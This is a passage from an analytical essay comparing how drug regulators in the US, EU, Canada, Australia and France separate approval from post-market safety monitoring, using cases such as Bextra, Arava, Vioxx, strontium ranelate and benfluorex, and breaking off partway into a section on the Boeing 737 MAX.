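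The approving office asked for more comparisons instead. The first was with an antibiotic that, like Bextra, contained sulfa. The monitoring staff thought this comparison was inappropriate because doctors had used the antibiotic for over 30 years against acute and sometimes life-threatening infections, whereas Bextra was a new treatment for chronic pain. They made the comparison anyway, and Bextra's rate was higher. In August they compared Bextra with other anti-inflammatory drugs, including Mobic, which had no reported cases. The approving office then changed its mind, and the boxed warning appeared in December.

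In February 2005 the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale. Two months later the agency asked the manufacturer to withdraw it, citing heart risks, skin reactions and the lack of any proven advantage over similar drugs.

Each request for another comparison may have been reasonable, but the FDA had no written criteria for when a risk justified a boxed warning. Without them, the approving office could keep asking for more analyses. GAO thought such criteria might have settled some of these disputes sooner. Two internal FDA reviews had already recommended them in 2000.

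Arava is a harder case to judge. When the FDA approved the drug in 1998, it knew that Arava could affect the liver. In March 2001 a member of the monitoring staff reviewing incoming reports found 11 cases of liver failure or fatal hepatitis and recommended that the label mention deaths. The approving office doubted that Arava had caused these cases and thought the existing label was adequate.

A year later the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban Arava, and the approving office asked for a new review. This time the monitoring staff concluded that the risks greatly exceeded the benefits and recommended withdrawal. The approving office convened a panel of senior staff, including managers from both offices. Most of the panel thought Arava was the likely cause in only 2 of 16 American cases. Outside liver specialists found some possible cases but no definite ones. The director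 of the monitoring office also disagreed with his own staff's recommendation.

In March 2003 the FDA took the question to an advisory committee of outside experts. The approving office presented its own analysis of the reports and did not let the monitoring staff present theirs. The committee voted unanimously that Arava's benefits outweighed its risks. The heads of the FDA's drug centre, which contains both offices, later criticised the monitoring staff's analysis for a "bias toward concluding that the risk is as large as possible". In June 2003 the FDA added severe and fatal liver injuries to the label.

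The recommendation to withdraw Arava may well have been wrong, and even a monitor with the power to withdraw the drug might not have done so, given the director's view. But the milder recommendation of March 2001 closely resembled the warning that the FDA adopted 27 months later, and a monitor that controlled the label could have added it much sooner. The committee's vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because the members never heard the case for withdrawal from the people who had made it. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, opposed advocates are useful because a neutral party hears them both. The FDA's advisory committee was something like that neutral party, but one of the advocates decided who could speak to it.

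The same thing happened with antidepressants. The FDA had asked manufacturers to identify suicide-related events in their trials on children, and an epidemiologist in the monitoring office analysed the results and concluded that the drugs were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The approving office suspected that the companies had classified events inconsistently, so it asked outside experts to reclassify every case. The epidemiologist agreed that this would be useful but said it would take months. In the meantime, he wanted the FDA to discourage doctors from prescribing any of the drugs except one to children with major depression.

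The FDA did not let him present his analysis when its advisers met in February 2004. The next month it asked the makers of ten antidepressants for stronger cautions about watching patients for suicidal behaviour. The outside experts finished in July, and in October the FDA announced that it had requested a boxed warning on all antidepressants about the increased risk in children. The approving office was right that better data could be obtained, but this did not justify keeping the existing analysis from the advisers. The directors of the drug centre and the approving office later told GAO that withholding it had been a mistake. The FDA added that such disagreements were infrequent and that the two offices cooperated in the vast majority of cases.

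### Why the approving office resisted

The offices could also act quickly. In April 2001 a member of the monitoring staff told the doctor responsible for Baycol about deaths from muscle breakdown, especially at the highest dose. The doctor agreed that the data were alarming. By July both offices were talking with the manufacturer about withdrawing that dose, and in August the manufacturer took every dose off the American market.

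| Drug | What the monitoring office raised | What followed | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baycol | Alarm about deaths, April 2001 | Withdrawal, August 2001 | 4 |
| Antidepressants for children | Link to suicidal behaviour, by February 2004 | Request for boxed warning, October 2004 | At least 8 |
| Bextra | Boxed warning, March 2004 | Boxed warning, December 2004 | 9 |
| Arava | Deaths on the label, March 2001 | Deaths on the label, June 2003 | 27 |

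The monitoring office had noticed the danger in all four cases, and most of the delay came from disagreement about what to do. One would expect this when the monitor can only advise, but four well-known cases cannot show how often such delays occur.

They also leave the cause of the resistance uncertain. An approver may be defending its reputation, as Carpenter argued. But the approving office did not defend its decision to approve Baycol's highest dose, which it had made only nine months before the alarm. With Propulsid, which could disturb the heart's rhythm, people in both offices wanted stronger action than the FDA took. The approving office's medical officer for the drug concluded that it should come off the market, while the agency kept rewriting the label. A study later found that the 1998 warnings had not significantly reduced prescribing to patients who should not have been taking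 it. The manufacturer withdrew Propulsid in 2000, five years after its first boxed warning.

The two offices also disagreed about what counts as good evidence, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), which drew on documents and confidential discussions with more than 30 current FDA staff. Most reviewers in the approving office were doctors trained to analyse randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. They often regarded reports of harm and studies of ordinary patients as "soft". The monitoring staff worked with such evidence every day and gave it much more weight, and each office thought the other's view was incomplete.

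The reason for the disagreement matters for the design of any split. If the approver is protecting its reputation, giving the decision to someone else removes the problem. But if the two sides trust different kinds of evidence, they will keep disagreeing after they are separated, and may understand each other less.

### What Vioxx does and does not show

Vioxx did more than any other drug to prompt calls for an independent monitor, but it is weaker evidence for one than Bextra is. Its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004, after one of the company's own trials showed that it caused serious heart problems. At a congressional hearing that November, critics alleged that the FDA had been too slow to act on evidence from 2001. But in 2001 the monitoring office had itself analysed the reports of harm and found them insufficient to show that Vioxx was the cause.

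The harm was hard to detect because many people who take arthritis drugs are old, and heart attacks are common among the old. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million older people take a painkiller for a year. Without the drug, 10,000 of them would have a heart attack, and the drug causes 2,000 more. Their doctors see 12,000 heart attacks and can't tell from any single one whether the drug caused it. If the drug instead caused 20 cases of liver failure in a group that would normally have one or two, doctors would suspect the drug in each case, even though it had harmed only a hundredth as many people.

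Trials provided better evidence on Vioxx. An earlier trial by the manufacturer had found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, another painkiller, and the FDA later added this finding to the label. Some FDA staff and outside researchers believed that the earlier studies already justified restricting or withdrawing the drug. But the monitoring staff did not typically use trial data in their safety analyses. An independent monitor that relied on reports of harm would probably have reached the same conclusion in 2001 as the monitoring office did.

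A new trial designed to measure heart risk could have resolved the question, but the FDA had limited authority to order companies to study a drug already on sale. Companies often promised studies voluntarily, but GAO cites an estimate that they completed only 24% of those due between 1991 and 2003. The FDA could not easily run the trials itself, because a long-term safety trial cost an estimated $3 million to $7 million and the agency's contracts for outside safety research averaged about $1.1 million a year.

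*The Unfinished Business of U.S. Drug Safety Regulation* (Evans and Flockhart, 2006) describes a further weakness. When a serious risk appeared, the FDA often had only an "on/off" switch, meaning it could let the drug stay on sale or press for its removal. It had few ways to restrict a drug to the patients who would benefit from it, and doctors were free to ignore the label. A new monitor that inherited the approving office's powers would have faced the same choice.

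### The case for an independent body, and the reply

Alastair Wood, Michael Stein and Raymond Woosley proposed an independent drug safety board in 1998, long before the Vioxx withdrawal. California Healthline's *DRUG SAFETY* reported at the time that they thought it unrealistic to expect the agency that had put a drug on the market to ask itself "did you make a mistake?" They modelled their board on the National Transportation Safety Board, and reporting to it would be mandatory. The FDA replied that its own reviewers could monitor drugs safely, and the drug industry's trade association objected to a second bureaucracy that would duplicate the agency's work.

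The board proposed in 1998 would have been independent, but not necessarily powerful. The aviation board it was modeled on can find fault with an airline or the regulator's standards and then suggest changes. A drug board with the same powers would still have had to persuade the FDA. Bextra's monitors were in the same position, although an outside board could at least have made its case in public.

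According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Drug regulation reforms suggested*, Stein and Wayne Ray proposed three independent centres in 2006, one to license new drugs, one to oversee compulsory studies after approval and one to inform doctors and patients. A tax on drug sales would pay for all three. Some new drugs would go only to a limited group of patients until independent researchers had established that they were safe and effective. This plan addressed the Vioxx problem more directly than the 1998 board did, because it would have produced new evidence as well as a new body to review it. Senator Charles Grassley had introduced a drug safety bill in April 2005. The Institute of Medicine lists it among the proposals to separate later safety work from drug review by creating an independent centre.

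The Institute accepted much of the criticism behind these proposals. It found polarised offices, poor morale and managers who dismissed the conflict as a squabble, but it advised against separation. Reviewers learn much about a drug during the years of trials before approval, and the Institute feared losing that knowledge if two organisations worked "in isolation from one another". It also wanted the same people to weigh benefits and risks, since critics already accused the monitoring staff of paying too little attention to a drug's benefits.

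The Institute instead proposed bringing the offices closer together and making them more equal. A member of the monitoring staff would join the review team for every new drug, comment formally on the drug's safety and write the recommendations for what should happen after approval. The two offices would then share authority over safety decisions about drugs on the market. The Institute also wanted Congress to set targets for the FDA's safety work, because the existing targets covered only the speed of review. If these changes failed to restore public trust, it conceded, Congress might have no alternative to a substantial restructuring.

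Mixed teams would have dealt with the handoff well, because a monitor who had sat through the review would know which questions the approver had left open. Joint authority is less convincing. Two offices with equal power need somebody to settle their disagreements, and at the FDA that would naturally be the director of the drug centre, who was also responsible for approvals. The fear that a separate monitor would be isolated is reasonable, but it rested on judgement, since the Institute had no separate American drug monitor to study. It had studied two offices in the same agency that already worked in partial isolation.

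### What Congress and the FDA changed

Congress gave the FDA more power and left both offices inside it. Under a 2007 law, the agency can order companies to study drugs after approval, change their labels and carry out plans to control particular risks, and it can fine companies that disobey. FDA's *Changing the Future of Drug Safety* (2009) describes how the agency used these powers between late March and the end of 2008. The agency approved 29 drugs on condition that their makers do further safety studies. It required new safety labelling for eight classes of drugs and three individual drugs, and it approved 25 risk-control plans, four of which restricted distribution.

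These powers addressed two of the complaints prompted by Vioxx, the lack of trials and the "on/off" switch. They did not change who made the decision. In June 2008 the two offices signed an agreement to contribute equally to safety decisions, but the approving office kept the final say in most cases.

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) examined how far the balance had shifted. Besides officials, its investigators interviewed 52 employees in small groups, 22 from the approving office and 30 from the monitoring office, and each employee completed a questionnaire. None were managers, and all had worked in the drug centre for at least four years, so they had seen the old arrangement. Their answers do not represent everyone in the two offices.

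Two years after the new law, the FDA had transferred only one authority to the monitoring office, the review of brand names, which takes place before approval. It planned to hand over responsibility for reviewing certain safety studies and studies of medication errors, but had set no date. The office's monitoring role was still advisory, and neither of the planned responsibilities would have let it order a warning or a withdrawal.

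The monitoring office had become stronger, however. Its staff had grown to 193, against 928 in the approving office, which cut the imbalance from nearly seven to one to about five to one. An internal review suggested the monitoring office might still need to more than double in size by 2011. Of the 52 employees, 39 said the monitoring office had gained influence since 2006. Several of its staff said they now consistently received replies to their consults, even when the approving office did not follow them. But 17 of the 30 employees from the monitoring office said the approving office's view still carried more weight, while 14 of the 22 from the approving office considered the monitoring office an equal partner.

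The FDA had also started logging safety problems in a shared database, which held 394 active cases in July 2009. Staff could use it to assign work and follow deadlines. Three years earlier, GAO had asked for summaries of what the monitoring office had recommended and of how the cases had ended, but the database could produce neither. No one had used the formal procedure for scientific disputes, although 13 of the 52 employees had disagreed with an FDA decision that they thought could seriously harm public health. Some preferred to put their objection in writing elsewhere, some had never heard of the procedure, and three doubted that it was fair. The director of the drug centre still chose the chair of the panel that would hear a dispute and made the final decision.

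The 2007 law required the FDA to build a more promising tool for detecting harm, which became the Sentinel System, a network for studying health data held by outside organisations. Insurance claims and medical records cover patients whether or not a doctor suspects the drug, so they can show a rise in common conditions such as heart attacks, the kind of harm that reports on Vioxx could not establish. However, patients who take a drug may differ from those who do not, and over-the-counter medicines may not appear in the records. Sentinel was still at an early stage in 2009, and GAO's findings on staff and tracking also describe the agency as it was that year.

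### Did the changes lead to faster detection?

None of the studies discussed here links the FDA's reorganisations to faster detection of harm. GAO asked employees about influence and communication, and did not measure how long the FDA took to notice a danger or act on it. Some employees thought the extra meetings between the offices had slowed decisions.

Counting withdrawals would not settle the question either, because so few drugs are withdrawn. The Institute of Medicine notes that 15 drugs left the US market for safety reasons between 1985 and 2000. The withdrawal rate rose from under 2% of approvals in one four-year period to over 5% in the next, and the FDA attributed such changes to the small numbers.

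*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Downing, Shah and colleagues, gives a broader measure. Of the 222 drugs it studied, 32% later had a safety event. Medical Xpress reports that the 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only 3 withdrawals, over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. But the study counts an event when the FDA acts, so a rise in the count could mean that drugs had become more dangerous or that the agency had become more alert.

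The median time to a drug's first event, 4.2 years, is also hard to interpret because it is measured from approval rather than from the first sign of trouble. Bextra received its boxed warning 37 months after approval, but the monitoring office had recommended the warning only nine months earlier. A reform that halved the nine-month dispute would have shortened the total by about an eighth.

The 4.2 years is not directly comparable with the median of 2.2 years in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, which covers drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, so the difference does not show that the FDA had become quicker. Of the 36 cancer drugs with a safety action in that study, 33 had received new warnings and precautions on their labels, a milder step that Downing and colleagues did not include. The cancer drugs had also all gone through accelerated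 approval, which Downing and colleagues associated with more safety events.

There is better evidence about how the approver's working conditions affect the problems the monitor later has to handle. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Carpenter and two colleagues examined drugs approved since 1993 to see whether the deadlines affected safety. According to MM+M, 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline (about 14 drugs) later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the 216 others (about 6).

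Reviewers may have rushed the last-minute approvals, or they may have taken longer to review doubtful drugs. Using their broader measure, Downing and colleagues also found that drugs approved close to a deadline had more safety events, at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, so speed alone does not seem to be the danger. The quickest reviews may have been of drugs with the clearest evidence. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and colleagues concluded that the FDA should rely more on staffing and less on deadlines.

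Whatever the explanation, an approver knows which of its decisions came just before a deadline, and it could ask the monitor to watch those products more closely. Testing whether a reorganisation speeds up detection would require records of when each signal first arrived, when the monitor recommended action and when the approver took it, for drugs before and after the change.

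## What do other countries' arrangements for drug safety show?

The FDA kept its monitoring and approving offices in one agency. Other drug regulators have separated the two roles further, or have moved only some of the monitor's tasks elsewhere. Bhasale, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2021) compared the arrangements in the United States, the European Union (EU), Canada and Australia in *Postmarket Safety Communication for Protection of Public Health*. In all four, one group approves a drug and a different group monitors it once it is on sale. But in their assessment, only the EU also separates the authority to make decisions about drugs already on the market.

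That assessment is generous to the EU, whose safety committee can only make recommendations. One of the seven authors worked at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the committee, and another was a former committee member.

### Two committees in one European agency

The withdrawal of Vioxx in 2004 prompted calls for independent monitoring in Europe too. Thomas Lönngren, then head of the EMA, told the Financial Times that independent networks of intensive drug monitoring were urgently needed. Houlton, a correspondent for the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, took this as support for a safety watchdog separate from the approver. But a network can gather evidence independently and still hand it to the approver. Lönngren's proposal also addressed a more basic weakness, the EMA's reliance on authorities in 25 countries to collect reports of harm. Drug companies generally welcomed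 closer monitoring but opposed a separate body, because they thought approvals were already too slow and feared another layer of bureaucracy.

The EU eventually put a new committee inside the EMA, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which began work in 2012. *Pharmacovigilance Referrals* (Stadler, 2013), a master's thesis on the reform, reports that the European Commission considered the old rules too complicated and unclear about who was responsible for what. PRAC replaced a working party that had advised the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which assesses new drugs. Each member state appoints a member to each committee, so a national regulator can have staff on both, as the Dutch one does.

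The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* on safety reviews describes how a drug with a single EU-wide approval is reviewed. The European Commission requests the review. The agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) appoints members to lead it, questions the manufacturer and adopts a recommendation. The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) then gives the agency's opinion, which may differ from PRAC's recommendation, and the Commission makes the legally binding decision.

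PRAC is formally an advisory body, as the FDA's monitoring office was, but its advice is much harder to ignore. According to the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board (MEB), the CHMP has 30 days to respond to a PRAC recommendation. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee Rules of Procedure* (2021), the agency publishes PRAC's main conclusions before the CHMP meets. It also publishes the names of members who disagreed and their reasons. The FDA's monitoring staff could not count on a reply or on a chance to present their case to outside advisers.

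Before a new drug is approved, PRAC also advises on its risk management plan, which covers the drug's risks and the studies its manufacturer must carry out once the drug is on sale. The monitor therefore knows at least some of the approver's open questions from the start. The Institute of Medicine hoped to achieve the same thing by putting monitoring staff on the FDA's review teams.

PRAC needs an absolute majority to recommend changing a drug's approval. Without one, it recommends leaving the approval as it is. PRAC cannot suspend a drug itself, but in an emergency the national regulator of any member state may suspend it in that country until the EU reaches a decision.

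### Strontium ranelate

The EU approved strontium ranelate, an osteoporosis drug sold as Protelos and Osseor, in September 2004. In April 2013, after PRAC had examined the manufacturer's routine safety report, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended against giving the drug to patients with certain heart and circulatory problems. A full review began the next month. The EMA's *Protelos and Osseor* records that PRAC recommended suspending the drug on 9 January 2014. On 20 February the CHMP recommended keeping it on sale with tighter restrictions, and on 15 April the Commission agreed with the CHMP.

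The two committees worked from the same trials, in which 7,572 postmenopausal women took either the drug or a placebo. The European Medicines Agency's *CHMP scientific conclusions and PRAC Assessment report* (2014) gives these results.

| Event | Difference per 1,000 patients treated for a year |
|---|---|
| New spinal fractures | 15 fewer |
| Other fractures | 5 fewer |
| Hip fractures alone | About 0.4 fewer, which could be chance |
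| Serious heart disorders | 4 more, including 2 heart attacks |
| Blood clots and blockages | 4 more, including 2 in the veins |

On a simple count, the drug prevented more events than it caused. But PRAC pointed out that spinal fractures found on X-rays usually cause no symptoms, whereas a broken hip can disable or kill. It also considered rarer harms, such as severe skin reactions, and concluded that the drug's modest benefit did not justify the risks.

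The committees disagreed about whether the restrictions of 2013 had already dealt with the drug's risk to the heart. Among all the women in the trials, the odds of a heart attack were 1.6 times as high on the drug as on the placebo. When the manufacturer excluded women with the conditions that now ruled out treatment, the ratio fell to 0.99. The CHMP saw a "clear tendency" for the extra risk to disappear. PRAC thought the smaller group offered little reassurance. The 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.04 supports its caution, because the data were compatible with the drug halving the odds of a heart attack or doubling them. The CHMP accepted that the analysis was weak, but also cited three studies of ordinary patients, none of which found evidence of more heart attacks.

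PRAC and the CHMP also disagreed about whether doctors could keep applying the restrictions. PRAC doubted it, because patients would take the drug for years, and an elderly patient whose heart was healthy at the start might later develop heart problems. The CHMP replied that assessing heart risk is a routine part of a doctor's work, and most of the outside experts PRAC had consulted also thought the risk manageable. The new conditions included checks every 6 to 12 months and a study of whether doctors were complying.

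The third disagreement was about the drug's benefit. Its approval for preventing hip fractures was based on an analysis of a high-risk subgroup in one trial, done after the trial ended. When PRAC pooled all the trials, it no longer saw the effect. The CHMP answered that there was no basis for questioning the claim because no important new data on hip fractures had appeared since approval.

In this case the approving committee came closest to defending its past decision, as we would expect from Carpenter's argument about reputation. But it had a scientific reason for setting aside the smaller trials, which had followed women at lower risk of fractures, and for less time. It also accepted PRAC's account of the dangers and limited the drug to patients who could not take any other osteoporosis medicine.

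The members also did not divide neatly by committee. Fifteen members of PRAC opposed the suspension and suggested reserving the drug as a last resort, much as the CHMP later did. Ten members of the CHMP signed a statement that the restrictions were unrealistic, which was essentially PRAC's argument. The approver's reputation can therefore explain only part of the outcome. Informed people could reasonably reach either conclusion on this evidence.

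If PRAC had had the power to take the drug off the market, it would have done so in January 2014. That would have prevented some heart attacks if doctors were ignoring the restrictions, but it would have deprived some patients of their only treatment if doctors were following them. A later case suggests that PRAC's doubts were reasonable. In 2018 EU regulators tightened the restrictions on hydroxyethyl starch, an infusion that doctors were not supposed to give to patients with sepsis or damaged kidneys. The European Medicines Agency's *Hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion recommended for suspension from the market* reports that a follow-up study found doctors still using it outside the restrictions. PRAC recommended suspension in 2022, after the failed restrictions had been in place for about four years.

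PRAC's recommendation on strontium ranelate led to a binding decision within 96 days, although the decision differed from the recommendation. The FDA took nine months over Bextra's boxed warning and 27 months over Arava's new label. The EU's deadlines may explain some of that difference. However, PRAC had spent almost eight months on its review before it made any recommendation, so comparing only the final stage makes the EU look faster than it was.

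The committees also split in 2020 over ulipristal, which treats fibroids (non-cancerous growths in the womb) but can seriously injure the liver. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Ulipristal acetate for uterine fibroids*, PRAC advised taking the drug off the market, but the CHMP kept it for women who could not have surgery or whose surgery had failed. As with strontium ranelate, the CHMP agreed with PRAC about the danger but gave more weight to patients with no alternative. No one seems to have published a count of how often the committees disagree, but an outside researcher could make one, because the agency publishes PRAC's full recommendations together with the final outcomes.

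### Moving only some of the tasks

A country can also have an outside body collect reports of suspected side effects and leave everything else to the regulator. Khan and colleagues described a university centre in New Zealand that does this. In the Netherlands, a foundation called Lareb collects the reports, while the MEB approves drugs. Some doctors may find it easier to report a mere suspicion to a university or a foundation than to a government office. But the regulator still decides what to do, so it still has reasons to resist reversing an approval. An outside collector mainly makes it harder for the regulator to claim that it never received the warning.

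Canada moved more of the work to a separate directorate, but kept it inside Health Canada, the government's health department. The Marketed Health Products Directorate monitors drugs on sale and handles public warnings about them. The directorates that approved the drugs control changes to the prescribing information, which tells doctors how to use a drug and what its risks are. When a new danger calls for both a warning and a change to that information, the directorates have to consult each other.

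Bhasale and colleagues report that Canada's Auditor General found in 2011 that this division contributed to inaction and delays. One group recommended safety changes, and another had to raise them with the company. The procedures for carrying out recommendations were also inadequate, and companies could decide whether to comply.

The finding is direct evidence that warnings can stall when one office passes them to another, even within one department. But a combined body would also have struggled with companies that were free to refuse. Canada later addressed that weakness with Vanessa's Law, which lets Health Canada obtain safety data from companies and recall drugs that pose a serious or imminent risk. The law didn't bring the tasks together, and in 2021 Bhasale and colleagues found that the directorates that approve drugs were still responsible for the prescribing information.

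Australia divides the work in much the same way. One branch of its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), monitors drugs and issues warnings, while another approves drugs and assesses changes to their prescribing information. Until 2017 the TGA also had a committee of outside experts devoted to the safety of drugs on sale. It abolished that committee five years after the EU created a drug safety committee in 2012, and gave the work to a general committee that mostly advises on approvals.

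### Benfluorex in France

France had a combined body, the drug agency AFSSAPS, when benfluorex became a national scandal. Servier, which also made strontium ranelate, had sold benfluorex in France since 1976 under the name Mediator, as an additional treatment for diabetes. The drug was chemically related to fenfluramine, which left the market in 1997. Like fenfluramine, it was suspected of damaging heart valves and causing high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

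| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The French regulator ordered extra monitoring of benfluorex |
| 1999 | A separate committee found too little medical benefit to justify public funding |
| 2003 | Servier stopped selling the drug in Spain, citing commercial reasons |
| 2006 | The funding committee repeated its finding |
| 2007 | The regulator restricted the drug's approved uses |
| 2009 | Benfluorex left the French market on 30 November |

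According to Stadler, more than ten years passed between the first warning inside the French regulator and the ban. The regulator had therefore detected the signal early but failed to assess it properly and act on it in time. Estimates of the number of deaths range from 500 to 2,000.

In 2010 the health minister asked the General Inspection of Social Affairs, a government inspectorate, to find out why. *New drug regulations in France* (Rémuzat, Toumi and Falissard, 2013) summarises its report. The inspectors could not explain why AFSSAPS had tolerated a drug with no real therapeutic effect. They described an agency that was overworked, had slow procedures and feared legal disputes with companies. They also blamed conflicts of interest and the industry's influence over the agency.

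A combined body reluctant to reverse its own decisions would probably have behaved much like this, but the inspectors' explanations do not depend on that motive. A separate monitor with the same workload, fear of lawsuits and expert ties to industry might have done no better.

The benfluorex case also shows that a second institution may not act when the first is slow. France's Transparency Committee, which advises on whether public health insurance should pay for a drug, found in November 1999 and again in May 2006 that the medical benefit of benfluorex was insufficient. It could have recommended action based on its own findings, but it did not put benfluorex on the list of drugs that should lose their funding because it was waiting for AFSSAPS to finish reassessing the drug's benefits and risks.

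Information also got lost between countries. When Servier stopped selling the drug in Spain, it gave a commercial explanation, which gave other regulators no cause to re-examine the drug's safety. In 2012 the EU changed its rules to require companies that withdraw a drug to declare whether safety was the reason. Regulators could miss a safety problem with an AI model in the same way if its developer retired it in one country without explaining why.

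French legislators responded to the scandal by passing a law in December 2011 that replaced AFSSAPS with a new agency, the ANSM. The ANSM can demand further studies after approval, including comparisons with other treatments, and can fine companies that fail to report harm. The law also requires experts and officials to declare their interests, and it protects whistleblowers who report adverse events. But like AFSSAPS, the ANSM both approves drugs and monitors them, because France chose to strengthen the combined agency instead of splitting it.

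### Counting safety warnings across countries

Individual cases like these can show how an arrangement fails, but not how often. In 2019, Lucy Perry, Barbara Mintzes and colleagues tried to measure regulators' behaviour more broadly. They collected 1,441 safety advisories that the American, British, Canadian and Australian regulators issued from 2007 to 2016. The advisories, which are public notices about a drug's risks such as letters to doctors or website alerts, covered 680 combinations of a drug and a risk. The researchers counted how many of these combinations each regulator had warned about, leaving out drugs that its country had not approved. Brennan (2019) reports the results in *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory*.

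| Regulator | Risks of drugs approved there | Risks it warned about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 657 | 344 | 52.4% |
| Canada | 635 | 317 | 49.9% |
| United States | 647 | 265 | 41.0% |
| Australia | 619 | 183 | 29.6% |

The University of Sydney's *Are Australians kept in the dark about new risks of medicines?* (2019) reports that the regulators were consistent in their decisions to warn only 10% of the time. Bhasale and colleagues report that, for drugs on sale in all four countries, all four regulators issued an advisory for only 40 of 573 risks (7%).

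Canada and Australia show why it would be a mistake to rank institutional designs by these percentages. Both have a monitoring unit that issues warnings and an approving unit that controls the prescribing information, yet Canada warned about half of the risks and Australia about three in ten. Something other than the division of tasks must account for that gap, which is as large as any difference that might be attributed to separation. The researchers pointed to national policy and the resources available for monitoring.

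The percentages also don't measure how good the regulators were. A regulator that published every unconfirmed suspicion would rank first, and one that issued the right warning three years late would score the same as one that issued it immediately.

Gerald Dal Pan, the director of the FDA's monitoring office, raised another objection. He argued that regulators mainly communicate new risks by changing a drug's label, and that each has its own criteria for issuing an advisory as well. A case that Bhasale and colleagues examined supports his argument. When evidence emerged that certain diabetes drugs might cause sudden kidney damage, the FDA issued an alert and changed the labels of the whole class. The EMA changed the label of one of the drugs, canagliflozin, but issued no advisory, so a count of advisories would miss its response.

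*Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* is closer to a controlled comparison because it covers only drugs that the EMA had assessed. It includes 185 new medicines approved from 2001 to 2010 and available in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. By April 2013, there had been 95 safety letters or withdrawals for these medicines. Of these, 20 were made public by all four national regulators and 16 by only one. The approver was the same in every case, so it cannot explain why the countries differed. Some of the variation may only reflect which letters the regulators posted online.

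Regulators also copy one another's warnings, which makes the comparison even harder. *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products* (Pérez-Salazar, Yataco-Camarena and Rodríguez-Tanta, 2026) covers 153 notes about adverse reactions that the regulators of Peru and Chile issued between 2014 and 2023. Both regulators relied mainly on alerts from the FDA. Larger regulators also learn from one another, and companies must tell the TGA within 72 hours when a foreign regulator acts on a safety problem. If a well-designed monitor in one country finds a danger early, regulators elsewhere can issue the same warning soon afterwards, and all of their warnings would count equally in the totals. The low agreement among the four regulators shows that they did not copy everything, but the totals don't show which warnings each would have issued alone.

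Even if the counts were perfect, four regulators would be too few to separate the effect of structure from those of budget, population and access to health records. The EU also created PRAC halfway through Perry and colleagues' study period, when the United Kingdom was still part of the EU system. Maor's ten-country study covered more regulators but measured press coverage. Bhasale and colleagues add that the EMA is hard to compare with a national regulator because it serves many countries. They conclude that it is impossible to tell whether the EMA's arrangement leads to better or faster decisions.

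None of these studies measured the time from the first signal to the regulator's action, which is the figure that matters most for judging separation. Researchers could use public records to measure it in only some places. The EMA publishes a list of the signals that PRAC has discussed and whether each led to a label change, and the FDA publishes a list of the possible problems it has found in its database of reports. Bhasale and colleagues found no equivalent list in Canada or Australia.

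The most promising comparison may be within Europe, between safety signals that arose before PRAC existed and similar ones that arose later. But the reform that created PRAC also let patients in every member state report side effects directly and gave regulators more power to require studies. If regulators acted faster after 2012, any of these changes could be the reason.

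## What do aircraft, cars and medical devices show?

Drug regulators rarely publish the dates that would show how much time passed between a warning and a decision. Plane crashes and emissions scandals often lead to official inquiries with access to internal documents, which makes warnings easier to trace. These cases show where warnings can stop, but they are a biased sample because warnings that worked don't lead to inquiries.

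| Case | Who approved | Who monitored | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | The US aviation regulator, which delegated much of the work to Boeing | The same regulator | Inside the regulator |
| Diesel cars in Europe | National approval authorities | Hardly anyone | Between the researchers who measured the emissions and the authorities that could act |
| Cruise's self-driving cars | Two Californian agencies | A federal agency and the same two agencies | At Cruise, which left out part of what happened |
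| French breast implants | A private notified body | National authorities | Between surgeons and the bodies that could inspect the factory |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a combined body because it certifies American aircraft designs and also oversees their safety in service. It can let a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing in late 2013, and all 91 by March 2017, when it certified the first 737 MAX.

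The aircraft had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 29 October 2018, a false reading from that sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

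Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond when the aircraft's trim system runs out of control. The agency also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS. On 3 December FAA staff estimated that, without a redesign, there would be 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA must issue at least a safety order when the estimate is above 0.02 crashes, and it had already issued one.

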